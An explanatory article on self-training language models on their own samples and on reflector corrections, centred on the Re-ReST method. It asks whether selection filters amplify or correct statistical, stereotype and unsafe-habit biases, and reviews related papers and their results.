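# Self-training on a model's own samples and on zero-shot reflections: does it amplify or correct bias?

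## What do self-training, reflector and bias mean?

Self-training is a way to improve a language model by training it on examples it produced itself. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and writes by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. These examples usually come from people or a stronger model, but human writing is expensive and a stronger model may not exist. Self-training uses the model's own answers instead, usually after a selection step removes the bad ones.

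A model's answers carry its faults, so a training set of those answers can carry them too. The next version of the model should show a fault less often if the selection step catches it, but may show it just as often, or more, if the selection step misses it. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn that with *Re-ReST*, their self-training method, the biases in a model "can be amplified". The term reflector comes from the same method and means a model that receives a failed attempt, usually with feedback on it, and writes a corrected one. The agent is the model that makes the attempts and that developers want to improve.

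### One round of self-training

In each round of self-training, the current model writes several answers to each task in a set, and a scoring procedure rates every answer. The procedure might run code against tests, compare a result with a known solution, or use a second model that predicts human ratings. The developers fine-tune the model on the answers that score above a threshold, and the new model writes the answers for the next round.

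Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran such a loop on step-by-step reasoning in *STaR*, keeping any reasoning that ended in the correct answer. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They scored samples with a learned model of human preferences and raised the threshold with each successive fine-tuning step.

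Versions of the loop differ in details that matter. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original human translations in the training data, partly to guard against model collapse, a lasting degradation that can follow repeated training on generated text. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) left out human solutions, scored mathematics and code answers as pass or fail, and started each round of fine-tuning from the original model instead of the previous round's model. Restarting from the original model gave similar results on the training task and much better results on other tasks. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

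Selecting samples by their final answer can let bad reasoning into the training set. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the reasoning that came before it is kept too. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, a squirrel runs home and the question is where a small dog will be barking. The model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded that the answer was a tree, which is correct, so a filter on the final answer keeps this reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which applies ReST to groups of cooperating models, changes the selection step because of this problem. It first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn good scores, then picks the best attempt that follows one of them.

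### One coding task, three routes

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It comes with three unit tests, each of which runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the correct one. The inputs are 0, 1 and 4, and the correct results are 0, 1 and 10.

One of the agent's answers loops from 1 up to and including n. It passes all three tests and goes into the training set. The agent could already write this answer, so the new information is that, among several answers it was likely to give, this one works.

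Another answer stops the loop at n − 1, a common mistake in Python because its ranges exclude their end point. For n = 4 it returns 6. Plain self-training discards this answer, so the training set includes neither the wrong code nor the fact that it was wrong. If every answer to a task fails, the task drops out, so the set favours tasks that the agent could already do. Zelikman and colleagues saw their self-training loop stall for this reason. They then showed the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint from the training example. Accuracy on a commonsense quiz rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. When Singh and colleagues tried the same method in preliminary experiments, they got substantially more solutions that reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning.

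A reflector tries to repair failed code that would otherwise be discarded. It receives the task, the code and the test output, which shows 6 instead of the expected 10. It rewrites the loop to include n, and the repaired code joins the training set if it passes the tests. The agent later trains on the task and the repaired code, without the failed attempt or the feedback. Discarding failed code uses only the "fail" result, while this method also uses the details of the error and adds a working answer to a task the agent may not have solved. If the reflector is a copy of the agent, the tests are the only outside source of information. A stronger model would also add its own knowledge, along with any of its habits that the tests don't catch. Developers can use the reflector without training it for this role, which researchers call zero-shot, or first train it on pairs of wrong and right answers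 that the agent sampled for the same task.

### What fine-tuning does with the kept answers

The usual method of fine-tuning is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's internal numbers, θ, so that the kept answers become more probable. The training program minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a task, yᵢ a kept answer to it, N the number of such pairs, and p_θ(y | x) the probability that the model writes y when given x. An answer with probability 0.25 contributes 1.39 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, so the loss falls as the kept answers become more likely. No term in the formula stands for quality or truth. Training raises the probability of whatever is in the set, including variable names, comments and bad habits.

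The result therefore depends entirely on the selection step. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a pass-or-fail filter as multiplying the probability of each answer by 1 if it passes and by 0 if it fails, then rescaling. Suppose the agent answers the summing task with the faulty loop 60% of the time, with the formula n(n + 1)/2 30% of the time, and with a correct loop 10% of the time. The filter removes the faulty loop, leaving 75% of the data with the formula and 25% with the correct loop, the same three-to-one ratio as before.

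The filter therefore leaves a habit's rate unchanged if the habit is unrelated to passing, and raises it if the habit is more common among passing answers, whether or not anyone wanted that. Zelikman and colleagues likewise concluded that the loop in their own method will amplify a bias that helps to solve the dataset. Their argument rests on the design of the method and applies to any filter.

### Data from the current model and from others

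Training data is on-policy when it comes from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when it comes from an older version or a different model. Self-training data starts out on-policy and becomes more off-policy with each update to the model. A reflector's repairs are off-policy for the agent, though perhaps only slightly if the two started as copies of the same model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared several points along this scale. They trained models on correct answers from a much larger model, on correct answers from the starting model, on answers sampled afresh at each pass through the training tasks, and by reinforcement learning, which samples afresh at every step and rewards correct answers. With the larger model's answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.2 percentage points on instruction following and lost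 27.8 on average across other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. Training on the starting model's answers also caused heavy losses, while fresh samples at each pass caused mild losses or none. Two of the other tasks were safety tests, so training on stale data may also make a model less safe.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar pattern for preference training, in which a model learns from a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. A 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own outputs. When it trained on another model's outputs instead, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly.

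### Four things called bias

In the **statistical** sense, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes it from random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A model that simulates a fair coin and writes "heads" 70% of the time is biased, although no single "heads" is wrong. To measure bias, researchers draw many samples and compare their average with a known target. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from a fixed model and split the error using the equation error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance from the average answer to the target, and variance is the scatter around that average. They point out that bias can't be computed without a target.

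A **repeated task error** is the same kind of bias, in a form that a test can detect one answer at a time. Suppose two models both fail a multiple-choice question, but one picks the same wrong option on every attempt while the other scatters its picks. Their accuracy may be equal, but only the consistent model has a bias. This matters because a majority vote over many samples can remove scatter but leaves a consistent mistake in place. For code, Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and split the error into bias and scatter. For a single known mistake, such as the loop that stops one step early, it is enough to count the attempts that contain it.

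For **social stereotypes**, the target is a norm of fair treatment, which somebody has to choose. NIST traces much of this bias to human prejudice and institutions as well as to data and algorithms. One common test compares the model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Another counts how often the model picks the stereotyped group when the text doesn't settle the question. A model can score well on accuracy and still be biased, because the answer key can contain the stereotype. The quiz that Zelikman and colleagues used, for example, has known gender biases. When asked where a woman should store her sunglasses, their model chose "purse" and gave reasons that did not mention gender. They found this encouraging, but it is weak evidence, since an explanation can leave out what influenced the choice.

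**Unsafe or dishonest habits** include helping with harmful requests, stating invented facts and agreeing with a user's false claims. Researchers measure the first as the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. They also need to test harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of factual failure. A model may hallucinate, such as by answering "London" when asked for the capital of France, or it may accept the statement that the capital is London, which the paper associates with sycophancy, the habit of going along with the user. Each failure has its own error rate, and one can fall without the other changing.

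### What amplify and correct mean

For all four, training amplifies the bias if the trained model shows the fault more often than the starting model on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that were not in the training set, and corrects it if the fault becomes less frequent. If the faulty loop turned up in 20% of attempts before training and in 30% afterwards, training amplified it. Held-out tasks are necessary because a model can memorise right answers to its training tasks and still show the fault on all others. The comparison also needs enough attempts, since chance alone could easily produce a rise from 10 faults in 100 attempts to 13.

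A bias's rate is easy to confuse with its share of all mistakes. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 attempts, and 10 of them are the faulty loop. After training, it makes 20 mistakes in 100 attempts, and 10 are still the faulty loop. The loop's share of mistakes has risen from a quarter to half, but its rate is still 10%, so training neither amplified nor corrected it. Accuracy still rose by 20 points, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that any particular bias shrank. A single training run can also correct one bias while amplifying another.

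### Two opposing expectations

One expectation is that a model cannot learn from its own output anything that was not already in it. The formal basis is the data-processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing data cannot add information about the source of the data. Li and colleagues apply it to self-training. Let X be the truth about the task, Zₜ the model after round t, and S any outside signal, such as test results. Then

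I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

where I(X; Z) is the amount of information that Z holds about X, and the last term is what the signal adds beyond what the model already holds. With no outside signal the last term is zero, and the information can only stay level or fall. With unit tests in the loop there is room for it to grow, although the bound does not guarantee that it will.

The opposite expectation arises because choosing a good answer is often easier than producing one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training cannot create information, but argue that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, even when finding the most probable answer is intractable. Through what they call sharpening, a model could therefore rank its own samples, train on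 the best, and learn to produce directly what it previously reached only by search.

Experiments support the premise. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to models from four families, and in each family the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. Models picked out better answers than they produced on a single draw, and the advantage grew with the number of samples and the size of the model.

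The theorem does not rule this out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation, which no real model has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the limit but allows that computation can make existing information easier to use, while new facts about the outside world have to come from observation or independent checks. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time might therefore reach 80% by training on the answers it selects from its own output, but it cannot learn a fact this way if that fact appears nowhere in its training.

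The dispute about bias is over whether the checker shares the model's fault. Li and colleagues note that random mistakes in the training signal tend to cancel over many examples, while systematic ones accumulate. A checker can also lag behind the model it judges. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not bring a matching improvement in its ability to judge them.

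## How does Re-ReST make and use reflector data?

Re-ReST (Reflection-Reinforced Self-Training) is a method for improving language agents. An agent works through a task in steps, such as searching an encyclopedia, and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Earlier projects usually fine-tuned such agents on attempts by a stronger model such as GPT-4. Self-training removes the need for a stronger model, but a weak agent produces few successes to train on, because agent tasks take many steps and one bad step can ruin an attempt. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the starting agent of Dou and colleagues succeeded on only 11.2% of its training samples. They added the reflector to turn some of the failures into usable examples.

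### The algorithm step by step

The agent and the reflector start from the same base model but have separate weights, so training one doesn't change the other.

1. The agent attempts each training task three times. A check, such as unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, scores every attempt and returns feedback. Attempts that score above a threshold go into the agent's training set.
2. Where the agent both succeeded and failed on the same task, a program joins each failure and its feedback to each success. These agent-sampled pairs go into the reflector's training set.
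3. The reflector, before any fine-tuning, tries to correct failed attempts. Corrections that pass the check also go into the reflector's training set.
4. The developers fine-tune the reflector on that set.
5. The trained reflector corrects each failed attempt from step 1 once. Corrections that pass the check go into the agent's training set.
6. The developers fine-tune the agent on its own successes and the trained reflector's successful corrections.

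Dou and colleagues leave the reflector out at test time because a deployed agent rarely has a reliable check on its answers, and correction without one can make answers worse. They chose three attempts per task to balance computation against results. The reflector could revise its corrections further, but they limited it to one round to save computation.

Unlike the agent's training set, the reflector's contains failed attempts, which serve as input, and the zero-shot corrections from step 3. Those corrections therefore influence the agent only indirectly, by changing how the reflector writes corrections in step 5.

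The reflector's two sources of data also cover different tasks. For example, the agent might make three attempts at the function from the previous section, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n: a loop that stops one step early, a correct loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2. Pairing the faulty loop with each correct answer gives two pairs. The agent wrote the formula separately rather than by repairing the loop, so the reflector learns from that pair to discard the loop and start again. The reflector sees the faulty loop when it writes a zero-shot correction, so that correction is more likely to change only the end point of the range.

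If all three attempts fail, there is no pair. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in ten fails three times in a row with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so most tasks of that difficulty contribute no pairs. Yet corrections on these tasks would add the most to the agent's training set. Zero-shot corrections can supply some examples from them, but only where the untrained reflector can already correct a failed attempt.

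### The two training objectives

Both models train by maximum likelihood, as described earlier. For the reflector, let x be a task, y⁻ a failed attempt and y⁺ an answer that passed. The loss is

L(θ_R) = −E[log p_R(y⁺ | x, y⁻)]

where θ_R stands for the reflector's weights, p_R for the probabilities it computes, and E for the average over the agent-sampled pairs and the successful zero-shot corrections together. The formula leaves out the feedback, but the training examples include it, and the reflector also receives it when it writes corrections.

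For the agent, the loss is

L(θ_A) = −E[log p_A(y | x)]

where the average runs over the agent's own successes and the trained reflector's successful corrections. The failed attempt y⁻ has disappeared from the condition. The agent is learning to give on its first try an answer that took the reflector a failed attempt and a test report to find. Nothing in this loss teaches the agent to notice or repair a mistake once it has made one.

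Dou and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse. Re-ReST already produces such pairs. DPO raised the Re-ReST agent's score from 29.6% to 31.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The score on MBPP, a set of Python problems, stayed at 56.4%.

### What zero-shot means here

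In Re-ReST, zero-shot means only that nobody has fine-tuned the reflector to make corrections. Most other work uses the term for prompts without worked examples, but Re-ReST's prompts contain two for HotpotQA, three for MBPP and one for ALFWorld. The untrained reflector therefore has a human-provided pattern to copy.

One HotpotQA example asks when the subject of the book *The Deliberate Stranger* was executed. In the failed attempt, the agent looks up the book, learns that it is about Ted Bundy, and answers "1989" without searching further. The reflection attributes the failure to the missing search, and in the new attempt the agent looks up Bundy and answers "January 24, 1989". HotpotQA scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer, so the first answer probably failed because it gave only the year. If so, the diagnosis is a plausible guess that happens to lead to the right fix.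 The MBPP prompt shows a function that subtracts where it should add, but one of the failed tests it lists expects 1 + 2 to equal 4, which no correct function could satisfy.

The feedback given to the reflector depends on the task. For Python code, it includes which tests failed and what the code returned. For HotpotQA, it includes the retrieved text and whether the answer matched the reference answer. For ALFWorld, it includes only whether the attempt succeeded. The ALFWorld reflector is called when the agent has repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or has taken more than 30 actions. In one case, the reflection was that the agent kept picking up an alarm clock instead of switching on a lamp.

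### Results on five kinds of task

The table gives test scores in percent. The training-samples column shows how often the agent succeeded alone and how much the reflector raised that rate. For HotpotQA, the rate is the share of training questions with at least one correct answer.

| Task | Base model | Training samples solved, without and with reflector | Before training | Self-training | Re-ReST |
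|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama-2-13B | 37.1 → 50.8 | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 48.3 → about 60 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-2-7B | 11.2 → 48.0 | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 |
| MBPP (Python) | CodeLlama-13B | 66.9 → 77.3 | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| GQA (questions about images) | CodeLlama-13B | 44.7 → 55.7 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Text-to-image, counting | VPGen | 57.6 → 67.6 (all three skills) | 72.2 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
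| Text-to-image, position | VPGen | | 56.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Text-to-image, relative size | VPGen | | 26.3 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA and MBPP came from ordinary self-training, and the reflector added about two points. The HotpotQA test has 500 questions, so two points are ten questions, and a score near 30% has a standard error of about two points, which makes that comparison weak evidence on its own. But the reflector also produced small gains in two other comparisons, adding 2.4 points with Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points (34.2% to 35.8%) when Dou and colleagues first trained the Llama-2 agent on 500 examples from GPT-4.

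The reflector helped more on ALFWorld, where it added 14.1 points, or about 19 of the 134 test environments, none of which the agent had seen in training. It also more than quadrupled the success rate on training samples. This fits the idea that a reflector helps most when the agent seldom succeeds and the check can still recognise a success. On MBPP, the agent could already solve two thirds of the training samples, which left fewer failures to repair.

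In the text-to-image task, a language model, VPGen, writes a layout that a separate model turns into a picture. A vision model, BLIP-2, then answers questions about the picture to check whether it fits the request. Self-training alone lowered the score for placing objects from 56.1% to 54.5%, the only fall in the table, while Re-ReST raised it to 58.2%. With 1,000 test prompts per skill, a fall of 1.6 points could be due to chance. The same evaluation system selected the training examples and graded the test, so any systematic error in how it judges pictures could enter the training data and still score well on the test.

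Dou and colleagues report that language models can't correct layouts without fine-tuning, so for this task they trained the reflector on agent-sampled pairs alone, without zero-shot reflections. The reflector still raised the success rate on training samples by ten points. Such pairs can therefore be enough to train a working reflector, at least where the base model can already write layouts.

### What training the reflector adds

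Dou and colleagues compared an untrained reflector with a trained one on HotpotQA, using Llama-2-13B. Without a reflector, the agent solved 37.1% of the training questions and, after self-training, scored 27.6% on the test. Corrections from the untrained reflector raised these figures to 43.7% and 28.8%, and corrections from the trained reflector raised them to 50.8% and 29.6%.

Training the reflector has a clearer effect on the training questions than on the test. The agent had failed all three attempts at 62.9% of the training questions. The untrained reflector solved about a tenth of these, and the trained reflector about a fifth. On the test, training the reflector raised the agent's score by 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. Adding more solved questions seems to bring diminishing returns, and four questions are too few to show that the trained reflector's data makes a better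 agent.

Memorised answers can't explain the whole increase in yield. The reflector's training set could contain right answers only to questions that the agent or the untrained reflector had solved, which is 43.7% of the questions if the zero-shot corrections were the same in both runs. The trained reflector solved at least another 7.1%, about 355 questions, that had no right answer in that set.

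The reflector also gives Re-ReST more tries at each task, so Dou and colleagues tested whether plain sampling would do as well. Re-ReST makes three attempts per task and one correction per failure, for at most six answers, so they ran self-training without the reflector on one to six samples per task. More samples solved more training tasks, but even six solved fewer than Re-ReST did, and the trained agent's score levelled off below that of the Re-ReST agent. The comparison slightly favours Re-ReST because it leaves out the compute used to train the reflector, which requires up to three more zero-shot corrections per task and then fine-tuning.

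A separate experiment in Re-ReST used the reflector at test time, without information about which answers were wrong. The reflector rewrote all of the agent's answers, and a majority vote chose among the originals and the rewrites. Three answers and three rewrites scored 32.0% on HotpotQA, against 30.8% for a vote over six answers from the agent. When the method had information about which answers were wrong, it scored 36.8%. This 4.8-point difference shows how much a reflector's value can depend on that information.

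### What the experiments left open

Re-ReST doesn't compare a reflector trained only on agent-sampled pairs with one trained only on zero-shot corrections. The HotpotQA comparison changes only whether the reflector is trained at all, and the text-to-image task had no zero-shot corrections to compare with. The results therefore can't show which source accounts for the benefit of training, or whether either would do as well alone.

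The Re-ReST experiments also ran for only one round. In a second round, the improved agent would make different mistakes, and a reflector trained on the old ones might fix fewer of the new ones. A habit that passes the check could also grow over several rounds, which a single round can't show.

None of the experiments measured bias. The limitations section lists amplified biases as a potential risk and recommends calibrating the method carefully before deployment. The scores in the table count only successes, so they don't show whether any particular fault became more common.

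On ALFWorld, the reflector raised the share of solved samples from 11.2% to 48.0%, so roughly three quarters of them came from the reflector. On HotpotQA, it contributed about a quarter of the solved questions. Any reflector bias that the checks miss would therefore influence the ALFWorld agent much more. The HotpotQA check covers only the final answer, so an agent could learn wasteful searches or lucky guesses from its own samples or the reflector's. But the reflector also adds harder tasks, which reduces plain self-training's bias toward easy ones. A direct test of whether Re-ReST amplifies or corrects bias would count how often a known fault appears in the starting agent, the self-trained agent and the Re-ReST agent on the same held-out tasks.

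### When training a reflector helps and when it hurts

Later results on reflector training are more mixed. In *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), small models answered questions, wrote a reflection on each wrong answer, and then tried again. The generator, which gave the first answers, and the reflector started as the same model. The process produced about 460,000 reflections from 17 source datasets, but only 13.9% of the second answers were right, which shows how weak an untrained reflector can be. The figure ranged from 4.3% for questions about a supplied text to 40.0% for causal reasoning.

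They then fine-tuned the reflector in four ways. In two, it imitated reflections that had led to right answers, learning to reflect and correct either together or in separate stages. In the other two, it learned to prefer better reflections over worse ones, judged either by whether the second answer was right or by GPT-4o. With Llama-3-8B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the untrained reflector brought accuracy to 36.2%, and the trained versions reached between 39.2% and 49.4%. On the BIG-bench collection of reasoning tasks, the untrained reflector reached 51.0% and the best trained version 71.2%, but another trained version fell to 45.4%. On MBPP, a coding test, two versions improved slightly on the untrained reflector's 45.8% and two did worse, including the version that was best on BIG-bench, which fell to 29.6%.

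These scores aren't comparable with those of Re-ReST, because the reflector was used at test time and the first answers it revised were selected using the reference answers. With this selection, even a second try without reflection raised LogiQA accuracy from 30.2% to 38.8%, which was higher than the untrained reflector's score. When the model itself judged which answers to revise, the best trained version still reached 50.2%, but another dropped from 43.8% to 32.8%.

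Training a reflector on one kind of mistake can also make it worse at correcting another. Li and colleagues trained reflectors on corrections from a single dataset and tested them on the others. A reflector trained on BIG-bench corrections reached 52.0% on LogiQA, compared with 43.8% for one trained the same way on LogiQA itself. But fine-tuning on competition mathematics removed almost all of a reflector's ability to repair code. It reached only 28.8% on MBPP, compared with 45.8% for the untrained reflector and 28.4% for the first answers alone.

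The same team ran Re-ReST as a baseline on LogiQA, where it scored 38.8%, slightly below STaR's 40.0%. Feedback in this comparison was only "correct" or "incorrect". This is one result on one dataset, but it gives some reason to doubt that a reflector will beat simpler self-training when the feedback doesn't identify what went wrong.

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, asked whether a reflector can learn a more general skill than correcting answers. Their reflector reads a batch of three or five attempts and rewrites the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task. The agent then gets one try at each of several new tasks of the same type, and its weights never change. The agent and the reflector were both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

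They trained the reflector by reinforcement learning. For each batch, the reflector wrote eight candidate prompts, the agent replayed the same tasks under each, and prompts that led to more successes earned a higher reward. Tests used task types absent from training, two in ALFWorld and four in MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games. Each test ran for ten rounds of rewriting. The figures below are the percentage success rates of each run's best prompt, averaged over ten runs.

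| Held-out task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, 3 attempts | Trained, 3 attempts | Untrained, 5 attempts | Trained, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| ALFWorld: pick two | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| MiniHack: put on | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
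| MiniHack: zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the direction is consistent, but any single gap is uncertain because results for the cooling task varied by 10 points or more from run to run. The gain over the initial prompt is less reliable because Shalev and colleagues picked the best of ten prompts using the same tasks on which they report its score. This inflates the scores of both reflectors but not the score of the initial prompt.

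Training the reflector did not always help on a different benchmark. A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six ALFWorld task types, reaching 39.6% against 56.7% on cleaning tasks, for example. With batches of five, the trained reflector did better on four types and worse on two. Shalev and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward. If no candidate prompt leads to any success, every candidate gets zero and the reflector learns nothing from the batch. This happens more often when batches are small and tasks are hard. Agent-sampled pairs have a similar weakness because they also require at least one success.

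### Reflectors that learn alongside the agent

Re-ReST trains its reflector once, before the agent changes. *RETROAGENT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to reflection during longer training. After each attempt, the model assesses how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson for later attempts. Both versions of the method use reinforcement learning to improve the model's actions. One also rewards accurate predictions of success, while the other relies on prompting alone for reflection.

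Training the reflector raised the success rate from 91.7% to 95.6% on ALFWorld, from 78.9% to 82.3% on the simulated online store WebShop, and from 32.6% to 38.3% on the puzzle game Sokoban. On MineSweeper the rate barely changed, from 47.9% to 48.2%. But the benefit depended on what information the reflector received. The untrained version received the true outcome and a contrasting attempt, so it could compare a success with a failure, while the trained version received a single attempt. When Zhang and colleagues gave the trained version the contrasting attempt as well, it scored 77.1% on WebShop, slightly below the untrained version's 78.9%.

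Their record of reflection accuracy is more informative for anyone who wants to repeat Re-ReST over several rounds. As the agent improved on WebShop, the untrained reflections became steadily less accurate, even though the true outcome was still available. The accuracy of the trained reflections fell early and then recovered. In this design the same weights produce both actions and reflections, so learning to act may have weakened the ability to reflect. Re-ReST avoids this problem by using separate weights, but a reflector that is not trained again could still become less accurate as the agent's mistakes change.

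### Teaching the agent to correct itself

Some newer methods drop the separate reflector and put corrections into the agent's own training data. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore many branches of the same task and collects good and bad branches that share a beginning. The agent reads the bad branch and labels one step as the first error. A program cuts the branch there, inserts one of ten handwritten remarks admitting a mistake, and continues with the good branch. In training, the wrong steps serve only as context. The loss covers the remark and the good steps after it, so the agent doesn't learn to imitate the mistake.

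These examples are agent-sampled pairs in which the right answer continues from the wrong one. After three rounds of collecting data and training, Llama-3.1-8B's average score across WebShop, the science game ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft rose from 20.00 to 70.71. A simpler variant, based on earlier work on the self-correction method SCoRe, let each bad branch run to its end before adding the good one. It reached 62.36, so the point at which the correction starts affected the score.

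Yuan and colleagues also measured recovery directly. They took the starting model's failed attempts, cut each at a random step and had other agents continue from there. Agent-R agents averaged 46.75, while agents trained only on their own fully successful attempts averaged 10.84 and got stuck more often in loops of repeated actions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that successful attempts can contain needless repetition in the middle, which isn't caught by checking only the final result. Re-ReST trains its agent only on answers that passed, including some corrections, and leaves out the mistakes that preceded them. It could have the same problem, though nobody has tested it for loops.

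*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses an untrained reflector. A frozen copy of the agent writes corrections, guided by a hint about how to recover from the kind of error at hand. The method keeps only continuations that complete the task, then deletes the hint from the training example. The agent trains on these corrections together with its own successes, and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent, based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 58.6 across five tests of long tool-use tasks.

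The hints come from comparing successful and failed attempts by nine models, the largest with 284 billion parameters, so the data is not purely self-generated. Dong and colleagues used several models because repeated samples from one model can cluster around that model's reasoning tendencies. Re-ReST takes both its agent-sampled pairs and its zero-shot corrections from copies of a single model, so the check is the main protection against a mistake all the copies share.

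## Which data teach self-correction better?

The Re-ReST experiments did not establish whether agent-sampled pairs or zero-shot corrections train a reflector better. The two sources differ in the tasks they can cover and in how the right answer relates to the wrong one. Experiments on self-correction, in which a single model answers a question and then revises its answer, give some evidence of how much these differences matter.

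### Which tasks each source can cover

A pair requires both a wrong and a right answer to the same task. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Three independent attempts all succeed with probability p³ and all fail with probability (1 − p)³, so the chance of getting a pair is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This chance peaks at 75% when p is 0.5. It drops to 27% when p is 0.1 and 3% when p is 0.01. It is also 27% when p is 0.9, because failures become scarce. Three attempts with mixed results always give two pairs, so tasks of medium difficulty dominate the training set. If half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the first half supplies 96% of the pairs. Making 64 attempts per task instead of three raises the chance of a pair at p = 0.01 from 3% to 47%, but takes 21 times the compute.

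A zero-shot correction requires a failed attempt and an untrained reflector that can repair it. Let c be the chance that the reflector repairs a given failure. If it tries once on each failed attempt, the chance of at least one working correction is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)c]³

| Agent's success chance p | At least one pair | At least one correction, c = 5% | At least one correction, c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
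| 0.5 | 75% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 13% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 14% | 48% |
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 49% |

Corrections cover more of the hard tasks whenever c is larger than p, that is, whenever the reflector is more likely to repair a failure than the agent is to succeed on a new attempt. The table favors corrections by holding c fixed, because a task that is hard for the agent is usually also hard for a reflector built from the same model.

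In practice, c varies widely. Dou and colleagues' untrained reflector couldn't correct image layouts at all, but it solved about a tenth of the HotpotQA questions that the agent had failed three times. In *R³L* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, a 7-billion-parameter model reflects on an attempt and tries again. The retry scored higher than the first attempt 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld, but only 36.5% on WebShop. These figures are averages over all of training. At the start, retries on WebShop brought almost no average gain.

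### Fresh answers and repairs

Because the agent samples the two answers in a pair separately, the right answer y⁺ and the wrong answer y⁻ to a given task x are statistically independent:

P(y⁺ | x, y⁻) = P(y⁺ | x)

A reflector that already knew how likely each right answer was would gain nothing from reading the failed attempt or the feedback, since the feedback depends only on the task and the attempt. Real reflectors lack this knowledge, and a failed attempt often contains useful partial work, so they may still learn to use that work.

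A zero-shot correction responds to the failed attempt and may keep that attempt's assumptions. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the failed code starts its running maximum at zero and skips the last number. A reflector might include the last number but leave the starting value at zero. That correction passes every test unless a test list has only negative numbers. An independent attempt might call Python's built-in `max` function and avoid both mistakes, though it could have other faults.

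In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a failed attempt influences the next one. They gave 11 models wrong draft solutions and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics, while GPT-5 lost about six at most. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B solved 78.3% of puzzles with no draft and 41.6% after seeing one wrong draft.

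Each solution to the Game of 24 forms a tree of arithmetic operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the model was told that the draft was wrong. Re-ReST discards corrections that fail its check, so this effect should mainly reduce the number of usable corrections. But corrections that pass may still contain patterns from the failed attempt.

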